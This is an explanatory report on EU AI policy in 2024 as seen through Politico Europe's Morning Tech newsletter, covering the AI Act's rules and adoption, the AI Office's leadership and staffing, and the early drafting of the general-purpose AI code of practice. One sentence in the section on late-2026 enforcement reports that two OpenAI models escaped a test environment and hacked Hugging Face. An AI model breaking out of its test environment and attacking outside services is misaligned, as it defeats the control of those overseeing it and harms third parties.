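# Politico Europe's Morning Tech in 2024: the AI Act's adoption and the new AI Office

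## The newsletter and the AI Act's adoption, March to August 2024

Morning Tech is the technology policy newsletter of Politico Europe, a Brussels news organisation that covers the institutions of the European Union. Its readers are mainly professionals in the city who pay to follow EU rules as lawmakers write them. It is separate from the American Politico's newsletter of the same name. The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, passed its last votes in the spring of 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. That year, the European Commission, the EU's executive, also set up an AI Office to supervise the most versatile AI models, and the office began work on a code of practice for the companies that make them. In September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published a report on European competitiveness that contributed to a new argument over how much the EU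 regulates.

Politico Europe started in 2015 as a joint venture between the American Politico and the German publisher Axel Springer, which agreed in 2021 to buy Politico outright. Morning Tech is a paid product. Politico Pro, the subscription service, sells daily newsletters, news alerts and longer analysis to organisations that need to track policy as it happens, according to the company's description on the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Media Partnership* page. The public figures on price and readership date from about 2018. Subscriptions then started at €7,000 a year and could run to the high five figures, and the paid products had about 45,000 subscribers. That number probably counts individual readers at subscribing organisations, since 45,000 contracts at the lowest price would have brought in €315 million a year.

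People without a subscription got some of this reporting second-hand. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, publishes *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, a free digest, every two weeks, of journalism and analysis about the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, from 2026, opens with a report by Politico's Pieter Haeck. In 2024 the digest credited Morning Tech by name at least once. Its 8 July issue, as summarised in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter*, mentioned that Morning Tech had published a letter from seven members of the European Parliament (MEPs) about the code of practice, "unfortunately behind a paywall".

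The public record of what Morning Tech ran in 2024 is therefore limited. A digest entry is good evidence that an item appeared and gives its gist, but the newsletter's emphasis, its lead stories and anything the digest's editors left out remain behind the paywall. The law's adoption is much easier to follow, through the institutions' papers and other outlets' reporting.

### What the law contains

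The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and sets stricter rules for riskier ones. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a plain-text copy in an archive of AI laws, has 113 articles plus annexes. The rules apply to companies outside the EU if they sell AI in the EU or if people there use their systems' output. The Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses, or systems built solely for scientific research.

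At the top of the scale is a short list of banned practices:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm
- "social scoring", which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in unrelated settings
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
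- inferring emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting individuals by their biometric data to deduce their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- real-time facial recognition and similar biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions

The police exceptions take up more of the article than any of the bans. Officers may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in crimes on a set list of serious offences. They need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it if they apply within 24 hours, but if approval is refused they must stop and delete the data.

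High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. Some qualify because they are products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts or medical devices, or are safety components of such products. Others qualify because their purpose appears on a list: screening job applicants, grading students, scoring creditworthiness, deciding on welfare benefits, assessing asylum claims, running power or water supplies. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, ensure accuracy and allow for human oversight. A provider can exempt a listed system by declaring that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document the reasoning and still register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption.

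Transparency duties apply more widely. Providers must ensure that chatbot users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images and sound in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the models pose "systemic risk". The Act uses that term for large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or society, that stems from the capabilities of the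 most advanced models and can spread through the products built on them.

The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The number was a compromise between the Council, which represents the member states and had wanted 10^26, and Parliament, which had wanted a figure below 10^25, according to a January 2024 note to national ambassadors, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the test, but may still argue that the model is harmless. Unless it succeeds, it must also test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

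Fines for using a banned practice go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%. In both cases the percentage exceeds the flat sum once turnover passes €500 million, so the percentage sets the maximum for large technology companies. For small firms the lower figure applies, so a start-up with €10 million in turnover risks at most €700,000 for a banned practice. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, while the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%.

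### From the December deal to the Official Journal

The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. After Parliament and the Council had each settled a position, they negotiated a single text in "trilogues", closed meetings in which the Commission also takes part. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat from the internal market committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal from the civil liberties committee, spoke for Parliament as rapporteurs, the MEPs who lead its work on a law. The fifth and last trilogue opened on 6 December 2023 and lasted 37 hours, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). European Sources Online dates the resulting agreement to 9 December. Politico published both free and paywalled coverage of the deal. In POLITICO's *Inside the EU's tense AI negotiations*,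 a free episode of the podcast POLITICO Tech, which is separate from Morning Tech, Tudorache described the talks to the host, Steven Overly.

Between that deal and 2 February 2024, when the member states' ambassadors to the EU voted on the finished text, observers feared that the German, French and Italian governments might still block it. The ambassadors' approval ended those fears. According to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), only editorial changes, such as renumbering, were expected from then on.

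The later votes were close to formalities because the Belgian presidency, which chaired the Council's meetings, had promised Parliament that the Council would approve the law if Parliament adopted the agreed text unchanged, apart from lawyers' corrections. In the January note, the presidency asked the ambassadors to endorse the text and authorise this promise, which it then made in a letter to Parliament on 2 February. From then on, any MEP who wanted to improve the text had to weigh the change against the risk of reopening the whole negotiation, with European elections due in June.

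Foo and Coulter (2024) of Reuters reported that a key committee vote on the AI Act would take place on 13 February. Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees then jointly backed the compromise, which MLex covered in *EU's AI Act passes crucial parliament vote*. For the full Parliament's vote on 13 March, the two committees' chairs tabled one amendment, number 808, which contained the entire agreed text. The Council of the European Union's second paper titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), dated 18 March, records that no one tabled any other. MEPs adopted the amendment by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, so about 85% of those taking part voted in favour. In *Here's what's in the EU AI Act, which just got approved*, Meyer (2024) of Fortune described the member states' remaining step as "rubber-stamping".

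Parliament had voted before its lawyer-linguists finished checking the text, which has to carry the same legal meaning in every official EU language. It therefore planned to adopt the corrected version before its term ended, using a corrigendum, a procedure for correcting a text without reopening its substance. Articles were renumbered after the January compromise. The rules on general-purpose models were in Articles 52a to 52e of the presidency's January note and are in Articles 51 to 56 of the published law, and the article on penalties moved from 71 to 99.

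The Council adopted the Act on 21 May, and JURIST's *EU officially approves world's first landmark AI legislation* (2024) reported that the vote was unanimous. The headline of Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) instead names the European Council, a separate institution where heads of state and government meet. Representatives of Parliament and the Council signed the law on 13 June, and the EU published it in its Official Journal on 12 July. The Act took effect on 1 August 2024, the twentieth day after publication.

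### The original timetable

Very little of the AI Act applied when it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The law set later dates for the rest, which fall on the second of the month, one day later than a simple count from 1 August would give.

| Months after entry into force | Date | What the 2024 text set for that date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 February 2025 | Bans apply, along with a duty on companies to train staff who work with AI |
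| 9 | 2 May 2025 | Codes of practice for general-purpose models due |
| 12 | 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, governance rules and most penalties apply |
| 24 | 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules apply, including those for the listed high-risk uses and the transparency duties |
| 36 | 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply; general-purpose models from before August 2025 must comply |

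The European Parliament's press release on the March vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed a 36-month deadline for high-risk obligations in general. The law set that deadline only for AI in regulated products, so an employer using software to screen applicants would have had a year less than the press release suggested.

Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine their providers came a year later, which the presidency had described to the ambassadors as an additional grace period. High-risk systems already on the market before August 2026 would fall under the rules only if their makers significantly changed the design, although those meant for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless. The code of practice missed its May deadline, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* noted, and lawmakers later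 moved the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, the dates now in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

### Reactions to the vote

The politicians behind the law were proud of it. In the plenary debate, Benifei called it "the world's first binding law on artificial intelligence" and credited Parliament with the bans. Tudorache said "The EU has delivered", and added that much work lay ahead, including rethinking education, labour markets and the conduct of war. Brussels Signal reported that when the Council voted in May, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said that Europe was "speaking with one voice on AI" and that the voice was not cloned. In a statement on 1 August, which appears in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, Breton described the Act as effective, proportionate and a launchpad for European start-ups.

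Benifei was satisfied but somewhat suspicious of the people who would apply the law. By July the former rapporteur was planning a parliamentary group to monitor the Commission's work and warning of the risks if the Commission handled the transparency provisions badly, according to the digest summaries at My Podcast Data. By late October Parliament had put Benifei and fellow MEP Michael McNamara in charge of that monitoring.

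Outside the institutions, the reception had been cooler from the start. Two days after the December deal, *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023) reported criticism from both technology lobbyists and digital rights groups. The rights groups mainly complained that the law had too many exceptions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for rights online, gave a mixed verdict in its newsletter headline, *The EU's AI Act Is Finalized; a Mixed Bag for Human Rights*.

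The best evidence for the complaint comes from the governments' side. In the January note, the presidency assured the ambassadors that the ban on biometric categorisation was "very limited" and that the compromise kept all the law enforcement exceptions the Council had asked for. It described the duty on some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights as a "light version" that was relatively easy to comply with. Police and migration authorities also register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. The presidency was trying to persuade sceptical governments to accept the deal, so it had reason to play up what it had won, and the bans on scraping faces and on inferring emotions at work are real restrictions. Still, on policing and borders, the critics and the presidency broadly agreed about what the text did but disagreed about whether it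 was good.

Business groups worried about cost and unclear duties. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, told Reuters in February that many of the rules "remain unclear" and could slow the roll-out of new applications, as Foo and Coulter reported. By July, start-ups were raising the same two concerns, according to the Future of Life Institute's digest. The complaint about clarity was well founded. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines, with practical examples, on which systems count as high-risk, and the rules for the listed uses were to apply six months later. A company that started preparing in the summer of 2024 would have had to work without those guidelines for a year and a half. The Commission's guidance on the banned practices came out only in February 2025, the month the bans began to apply.

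The cost argument is harder to judge because it depends largely on how many systems end up in the high-risk category. The lower fines for small firms don't reduce the cost of documentation and testing. The exceptions added to the uncertainty. A company is spared most of the high-risk duties if its system performs only a "narrow procedural task". But a company selling software that ranks job applications for a human recruiter, for example, has to decide whether the software is doing such a task or influencing who gets hired, and put that judgement in writing before the product goes on sale.

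## Who would run the AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office before Parliament had voted on the AI Act, which the office would enforce. Thierry Breton signed the office's legal basis, the short *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The decision took effect on 21 February, three weeks before the vote, so that preparations for the Act could start early.

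The decision put the office inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. The office follows the department's annual plan, and its head answers to the department's director-general, Roberto Viola. A separate EU agency would normally have had its own budget and management board. The decision added no money for staff. Officials were to come from people already in the department, and other staff were to be paid from administrative funds moved within the Digital Europe Programme, an existing EU fund.

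Viola explained the choice at an industry conference in February, which Greenacre (2024) covered in *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules*. The office would work alongside the department's supercomputing branch and the teams that enforce the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets, which already employed experts in algorithms. Viola also defended having one office both supervise and promote AI, as a way to look at "the two sides of the coin".

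In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, an opinion piece for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Petropoulos and Reddel argued that innovation, safety and regulation often conflict and questioned whether one organisation should handle all three. The decision supports their concern, since the same article requires the office both to enforce the AI Act and to contribute to the EU's competitiveness and growth.

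### What the office may do

The office's strongest powers are over providers of general-purpose AI models. It can request information from them, evaluate their models and ask for corrective measures. It can also propose fines, but the Commission formally imposes them. The 2024 decision describes the office as investigating possible breaches and "assisting in the preparation" of Commission decisions. A case might start with a complaint or an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. The office would then gather documents, test the model if necessary and draft a decision.

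The decision expressly left the powers of national authorities unchanged. For the systems they supervise, the office has a supporting role. It helps prepare guidance, passes information between authorities and runs the secretariat of the AI Board, where member states coordinate.

### The search for a head

In March 2024 the Commission said it would start looking for a head of the AI Office only when the AI Act had full approval, probably in May (Kroet, 2024, *Commission to look for head of AI Office*). Until then two existing DG CONNECT units, A1 and A2, were doing the office's work under their current managers, a spokesperson told Euronews. The Commission was already recruiting technical and policy staff, who could expect to start in the autumn at the earliest.

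In April, three MEPs from different political groups asked how the Commission would choose the director. Their written question, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024), called for an international expert with a proven track record and a deep understanding of the technology. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* reported that three MEPs, probably the same ones, were unhappy with the transparency and progress of recruitment. It also described worries about a small budget and an overloaded staff, when the Commission had identified 64 things for the office to deliver. Officials insisted that preparations were on track. On 16 May, Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported that Viola would not discuss the selection.

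Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997 who ran the Commission's directorate for AI and digital industry, was one of the names in circulation that month, according to Euronews (2024). The Commission confirmed her as head on 29 May. Kroet (2024) reported in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* that the announcement came sooner than expected, because officials, including Sioli, had suggested that formal approval of the new structure would take longer. Brandstätter and Hersey (2024) wrote in *EU AI Office unveils broader structure and plans for guidance* that AI developers finally had some clarity about who would supervise them.

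Kroet described the AI Office as a restructuring of an existing part of the Commission, and its first head was the director who already ran AI policy there. The three MEPs had hoped for someone with a more scientific background, but an insider who could start at once had obvious advantages because the first bans were due to apply within months.

The new structure took effect on 16 June with five units. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) listed their heads the next day:

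- AI Regulation and Compliance: Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy at DG CONNECT
- Excellence in AI and Robotics: Cécile Huet
- AI for Societal Good: Martin Bailey
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination: Małgorzata Nikowska
- AI Safety: vacant

Sioli was also to have an adviser for international affairs and a lead scientific adviser, but the scientific post was empty too. So the office had managers for robotics and innovation policy but nobody in either of the senior jobs devoted to testing the most advanced models.

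### The report about Tudorache

On 13 June, three days before the new structure took effect, the policy news service Contexte reported that the safety job would go to Dragoș Tudorache, the former rapporteur. Table.Media (2024) repeated the report, writing that Tudorache "will become head" of unit A.3, which evaluates and tests general-purpose models. The report was plausible because Tudorache knew the law as well as anyone and had pushed for an EU-level AI agency or office during the negotiations.

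It did not come true. Agence Europe listed the post as vacant four days later, and it stayed vacant for a year and a half. The Commission eventually gave it to Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 19 December 2025).

Contexte may have had good information about a plan that later fell through. The outcome doesn't show whether it did, but a company that had prepared to deal with Tudorache would have wasted its effort either way. Agence Europe's internal source, who suggested that news on the two empty posts might come in the summer, was much too optimistic. Insiders were accurate about who already held a job but much worse at predicting who would get one, so a subscriber in June 2024 would have done better to take "will become" to mean that someone was a candidate.

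### The scientific adviser

The adviser's post took even longer to fill. MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission first looked among its own staff. Petropoulos and Reddel thought this was a mistake. They argued that the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ an AI scientist of the necessary standing, and that a good candidate could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at a leading AI company. They added that the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified one in charge. They pointed to the American AI Safety Institute, which had quickly recruited the researcher Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety.

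Bertuzzi (2024) reported on 25 October 2024, in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*, that the Commission would accept outside candidates after finding nobody suitable inside the institutions. Internal politics had also delayed the search. The vacancy notice, the European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ran from 15 November to 13 December and offered a temporary contract at a senior grade.

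Dozens of people applied to be lead scientific advisor, but the job was still empty in May 2025, Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The Commission said it preferred a candidate from a European country. It had reason to be careful about nationality, because in 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from French President Emmanuel Macron.

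The Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser by the end of July 2026, more than 19 months after applications closed. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* named Abate, drawing on a press briefing of 30 July, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed the choice on 3 August. Abate works on the verification and control of systems whose behaviour involves chance, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The European Commission's list of scientific panel members, which includes Abate, gives his country as Italy.

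### Counting the staff

Published figures for the size of the office are easy to misread because most include everyone in it, even people who promote robotics or AI in public services. Only a few count just the people who work on the AI Act. The best known of these comes from Axel Voss, the German conservative MEP who had co-signed the April question. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) called the office "massively understaffed". Later counts come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025) and Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

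| Date | Staff | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 100 | Planned size of the whole office | Greenacre |
| May 2024 | 140 | Planned size of the whole office, with some 80 still to recruit | Kroet |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole office | Voss |
| December 2024 | About 30 | People working specifically on the AI Act | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | Full-time positions in the whole office | Kroet |
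| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole office | Transformer |
| July 2026 | 145 | Whole office | Soares |
| July 2026 | 72 | Compliance unit (34) and safety unit (38) | Soares |

The May 2024 announcement implied that about 60 people were already in place. If Voss's count was right, the office grew by only about 25 in the following seven months. In December 2023 the Commission had promised 80 extra people for the AI Act, but Voss complained that the new staff seemed to be spread across the office, including its work on international cooperation and AI for societal good. Voss wanted more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone by the end of 2025. In July 2026 those units had roughly a third of that number.

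The figure of 125 is also uncertain. The European Commission's web page for the office, *European AI Office*, still gave "more than 125" after May 2026, by which time the office had added a sixth unit, for health and life sciences. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told an MEP around the same time that the office had more than 140 staff. The office had taken about two years to reach the total announced in May 2024.

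Critics often compared the office with Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. Voss put its staff at over 150 and concluded that one country had five times the EU's capacity. That ratio compares the whole institute with only the 30 people working on the AI Act. It is also rough because the British staff had no law to enforce, while the 30 in Brussels had to cover bans and guidance as well as advanced models. Still, Britain did have more capacity, and its institute kept growing. By August 2025 it had about 250 people, some 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It had started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office.

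### Why hiring was slow

Pay is the most common explanation. Transformer found that recent job postings offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs monitoring the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but were not competitive for AI experts. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to offer more, whereas the British institute can exceed normal civil service pay.

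Hiring also took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute. Transformer wrote that staff must be EU citizens and that recruiters feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although Baneth thought the balance was a political wish rather than a formal rule. However, during the Scott Morton affair, the Commission said that EU rules let the institutions hire people from outside the Union under certain conditions. The British institute, by contrast, advertises that it can take nearly all nationalities for many technical roles.

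These explanations fit the technical jobs better than the management ones. The office recruited 27 specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit hired people from Oxford, Google and the British institute. A shortage of European AI scientists doesn't easily explain why the unit went 18 months without a head, since the job eventually went to someone with a background in digital policy. The internal politics that Bertuzzi reported around the adviser's post may have contributed to this delay too, but there is no direct evidence of that.

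The Commission mostly answered its critics with staff numbers and recruitment plans. In the autumn of 2025, the office said it would hire another 35 people by the end of the year, bringing its staff to about 160. The following July, it still had only 145. In the reply to the MEP, Virkkunen stressed that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

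### Powers and staff in late 2026

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. It can now also compel them to hand over information and, where necessary, give access to their models. Rules adopted on 20 July set out how the Commission evaluates a model, including through the interfaces that software developers use, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). A package of amendments to the AI Act, in force since 27 July, has also expanded the office's remit. It gives the office exclusive oversight of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee other systems, except those used by the EU's own institutions,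 which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees.

The office used its new powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Mätzler described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and read the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

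Some of its critics wanted stronger enforcement. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Voss then told a Politico podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The complaint is partly about the law. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the incident fell into a grey area, according to a New York Times report cited in the same issue.

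Staffing remains the more practical limit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted slightly fewer people in the safety unit than Soares did, but both figures are small for a team that has to examine the models of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigned for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The European Commission (2026) accepted applications until 8 September for contract staff, mainly for the compliance and safety units, on one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total. It has also proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

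## How the code of practice for general-purpose AI began

The AI Act left much of the practical detail about general-purpose models for later. For example, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the law doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief by Soder and Prović (2025), says lawmakers kept the duties broad on purpose so that new technology wouldn't make them obsolete. Companies would normally get the detail from European standards bodies, but those can take years to agree on a standard, and the duties were due to apply in August 2025.

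A code of practice could be ready sooner. Article 56 of the Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, nine months after the law entered into force. If the code wasn't finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. Providers can use an approved code to show that they comply with the law. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

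The idea came out of the last negotiations on the Act. The French, German and Italian governments thought it was too early to regulate the models themselves and worried about European start-ups such as Mistral, while Parliament wanted a full set of legal duties. According to Zenner and Kutterer's *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (2024), Breton in particular suggested codes as a middle way. (Kai Zenner runs the office of the MEP Axel Voss and worked on the negotiations.) The model was the EU's code of practice on disinformation. Many auditors thought the companies behind its 2018 version had promised too little, so by 2024 the Commission already had some experience of what companies write when left to themselves. After that first version, it had brought in civil society and pushed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair.

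### The letter in Morning Tech

In early July 2024, as the Future of Life Institute's digest noted, Morning Tech published a paywalled letter in which seven MEPs urged the AI Office to let civil society help draft the code. My Podcast Data lists the signatories:

- Brando Benifei, the social democrat and former rapporteur
- Svenja Hahn, a German liberal
- Kateřina Konečná, a Czech communist
- Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green
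- Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green
- Axel Voss, a German conservative
- Kosma Złotowski, a Polish national conservative

Hahn, Van Sparrentak and Voss had also written the April question about the AI Office's director. The wider group covered most of Parliament's political range, so the complaint was hard to dismiss as a left-wing objection to business.

The seven MEPs believed that the Commission planned to start with model providers alone. The companies might then "define concrete practices on their own terms", according to the letter as quoted in ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). The MEPs argued that dominant companies working in isolation would produce a narrow, short-sighted code with less influence outside Europe. They wanted other businesses, civil society and academics to be included in the process.

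Their fear matched press reports. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?* describes a Euractiv podcast discussing reports that the Commission would give the drafting to the industry and a consulting firm it had not yet chosen.

The letter reached a wider public within days, though with little credit to Morning Tech. The Italian news agency ANSA reported it on 11 July without mentioning the newsletter. The consultancy Publyon's monthly *EU Digital Policy Update* called the letter "unpublished". Its staff had either missed the item or thought that a text behind a paywall didn't count as published.

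Breton's answer also became public on 11 July. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* that the commissioner had told the MEPs participation would be based on an open call. The call would invite civil society, academics, copyright holders and other businesses as well as model providers. MLex, the news service Bertuzzi writes for, understood that the call might come the following week, but it came on 30 July.

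These dates alone do not show that Morning Tech changed the Commission's plan. Breton was replying to the letter, which the MEPs had addressed to the AI Office, and would have had to deal with it whether or not a newsletter printed it. Publication may have added pressure, because the newsletter's readers work on these files, but neither ANSA nor MLex reports that it did.

The letter's effect is uncertain. According to Publyon, Euractiv revealed around the same time that the AI Office planned to give civil society groups a consultation role. The call also came with a full timetable, eligibility rules and a working group structure. Officials could have prepared all that in under three weeks, but it seems more likely that they had started before Breton replied. The MEPs probably influenced how open the process became, or at least got the Commission to commit itself publicly.

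### The call and the consultation

The European Commission gave applicants until 25 August. Model providers had to operate in the EU or plan to, and civil society groups needed a presence there. Academics and other independent experts could apply from anywhere. Everyone accepted would join an online-only "plenary" and could choose one or more of four working groups. They could comment on each draft at the meetings or in writing within two weeks.

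The MEPs had won everyone else a place in the drafting, but providers, as the companies that would have to follow the code, would also attend separate workshops with the people drafting it. The AI Office promised to make these discussions transparent, for instance by giving minutes to all participants. Zenner and Kutterer, who otherwise thought the arrangements sound, wrote that because of the workshops the companies "will still dominate the drafting process".

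The AI Office opened a public consultation on the same day, with answers due by 10 September. It asked about transparency and copyright, systemic risk, and how to review the code later. In a letter on 8 August, technology associations complained that six weeks over the summer break was too short to collect their members' views, and asked for at least two more weeks. Kroet (2024), in *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation*, counted ten associations behind the letter, while the figure is eleven in the Future of Life Institute's digest, which cites Euractiv. They included the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and Allied for Startups, and some of them represented Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. The AI Office extended the deadline by eight days, to 18 September, according to its notice, which COMMUNIA reproduced.

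The Commission received almost 430 submissions and presented the first results at the kick-off plenary on 30 September, only twelve days after the new deadline. Nearly 1,000 people attended, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024). Breton, who had promised the open call, had resigned two weeks earlier.

The figure of 1,000 became the standard measure of how inclusive the process was, but it probably exaggerates the number of separate interests. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a critical report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, puts the number of organisations approached at nearly 400, so many of the people in the online meetings were probably colleagues.

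### The drafters and the first disagreements

On the day of the plenary the AI Office also named the chairs and vice-chairs, 13 independent experts in all. Each working group had its own subject:

- **Transparency and copyright:** Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, shared the chair.
- **Identifying and assessing systemic risk:** Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher, was chair.
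- **Technical ways to reduce systemic risk:** Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist often called a "godfather of AI", was chair.
- **How companies manage systemic risk internally:** Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP who works on AI governance, was chair.

These people wrote the code without pay. They did not need the participants' agreement, so they could adopt a rule that most of the plenary disliked. Most worked at institutions outside the EU, including universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. Before the announcement, three MEPs had questioned the timing of the appointments and the chairs' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

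Model providers and other respondents had already disagreed in the consultation about how much to disclose about data and how to assess risks, according to My Podcast Data's summary of the plenary.

Authors and publishers wanted to know whose work was in the companies' data. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that without a title-by-title list, authors could neither file complaints nor check whether companies respected their opt-outs. Companies replied that such detail was commercially sensitive. An industry paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, objected to revealing the terms of data licences and how companies acquire and process their data. It also objected to disclosing exact counts of a model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and suggested broad bands instead.

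The AI Office, rather than the code's drafters, handled part of this dispute. Its officials wrote the template for the summary of training content that the Act requires. Companies must use the template even if they refuse to sign the code.

The argument about risk was mainly over who should assess it. The industry paper opposed compulsory outside assessments, saying they could expose intellectual property and cause bottlenecks. The case for them is that a company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to find it safe. Soder and Prović found that the final code calls for outside evaluation only in certain circumstances. The providers therefore got at least some of what they wanted.

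### Four versions in eight months

The chairs held a workshop with providers on 23 October and published their first draft on 14 November 2024. It ran to 36 pages and left many questions open. Participants discussed it in a week of meetings and had until 28 November to comment, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The drafters received 354 written comments, the Commission reported, and released a 66-page second draft on 19 December. The third draft followed on 11 March 2025 with 18 commitments, of which two applied to all providers and 16 only to providers of models with systemic risk.

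Some of the same MEPs intervened again over the third draft. The first draft had treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk that providers had to consider, and the second referred more generally to manipulation that threatened democratic values. Both also included large-scale discrimination. In the third, risks to democracy and fundamental rights appeared only on a list "for potential consideration" (Meyer, 2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*).

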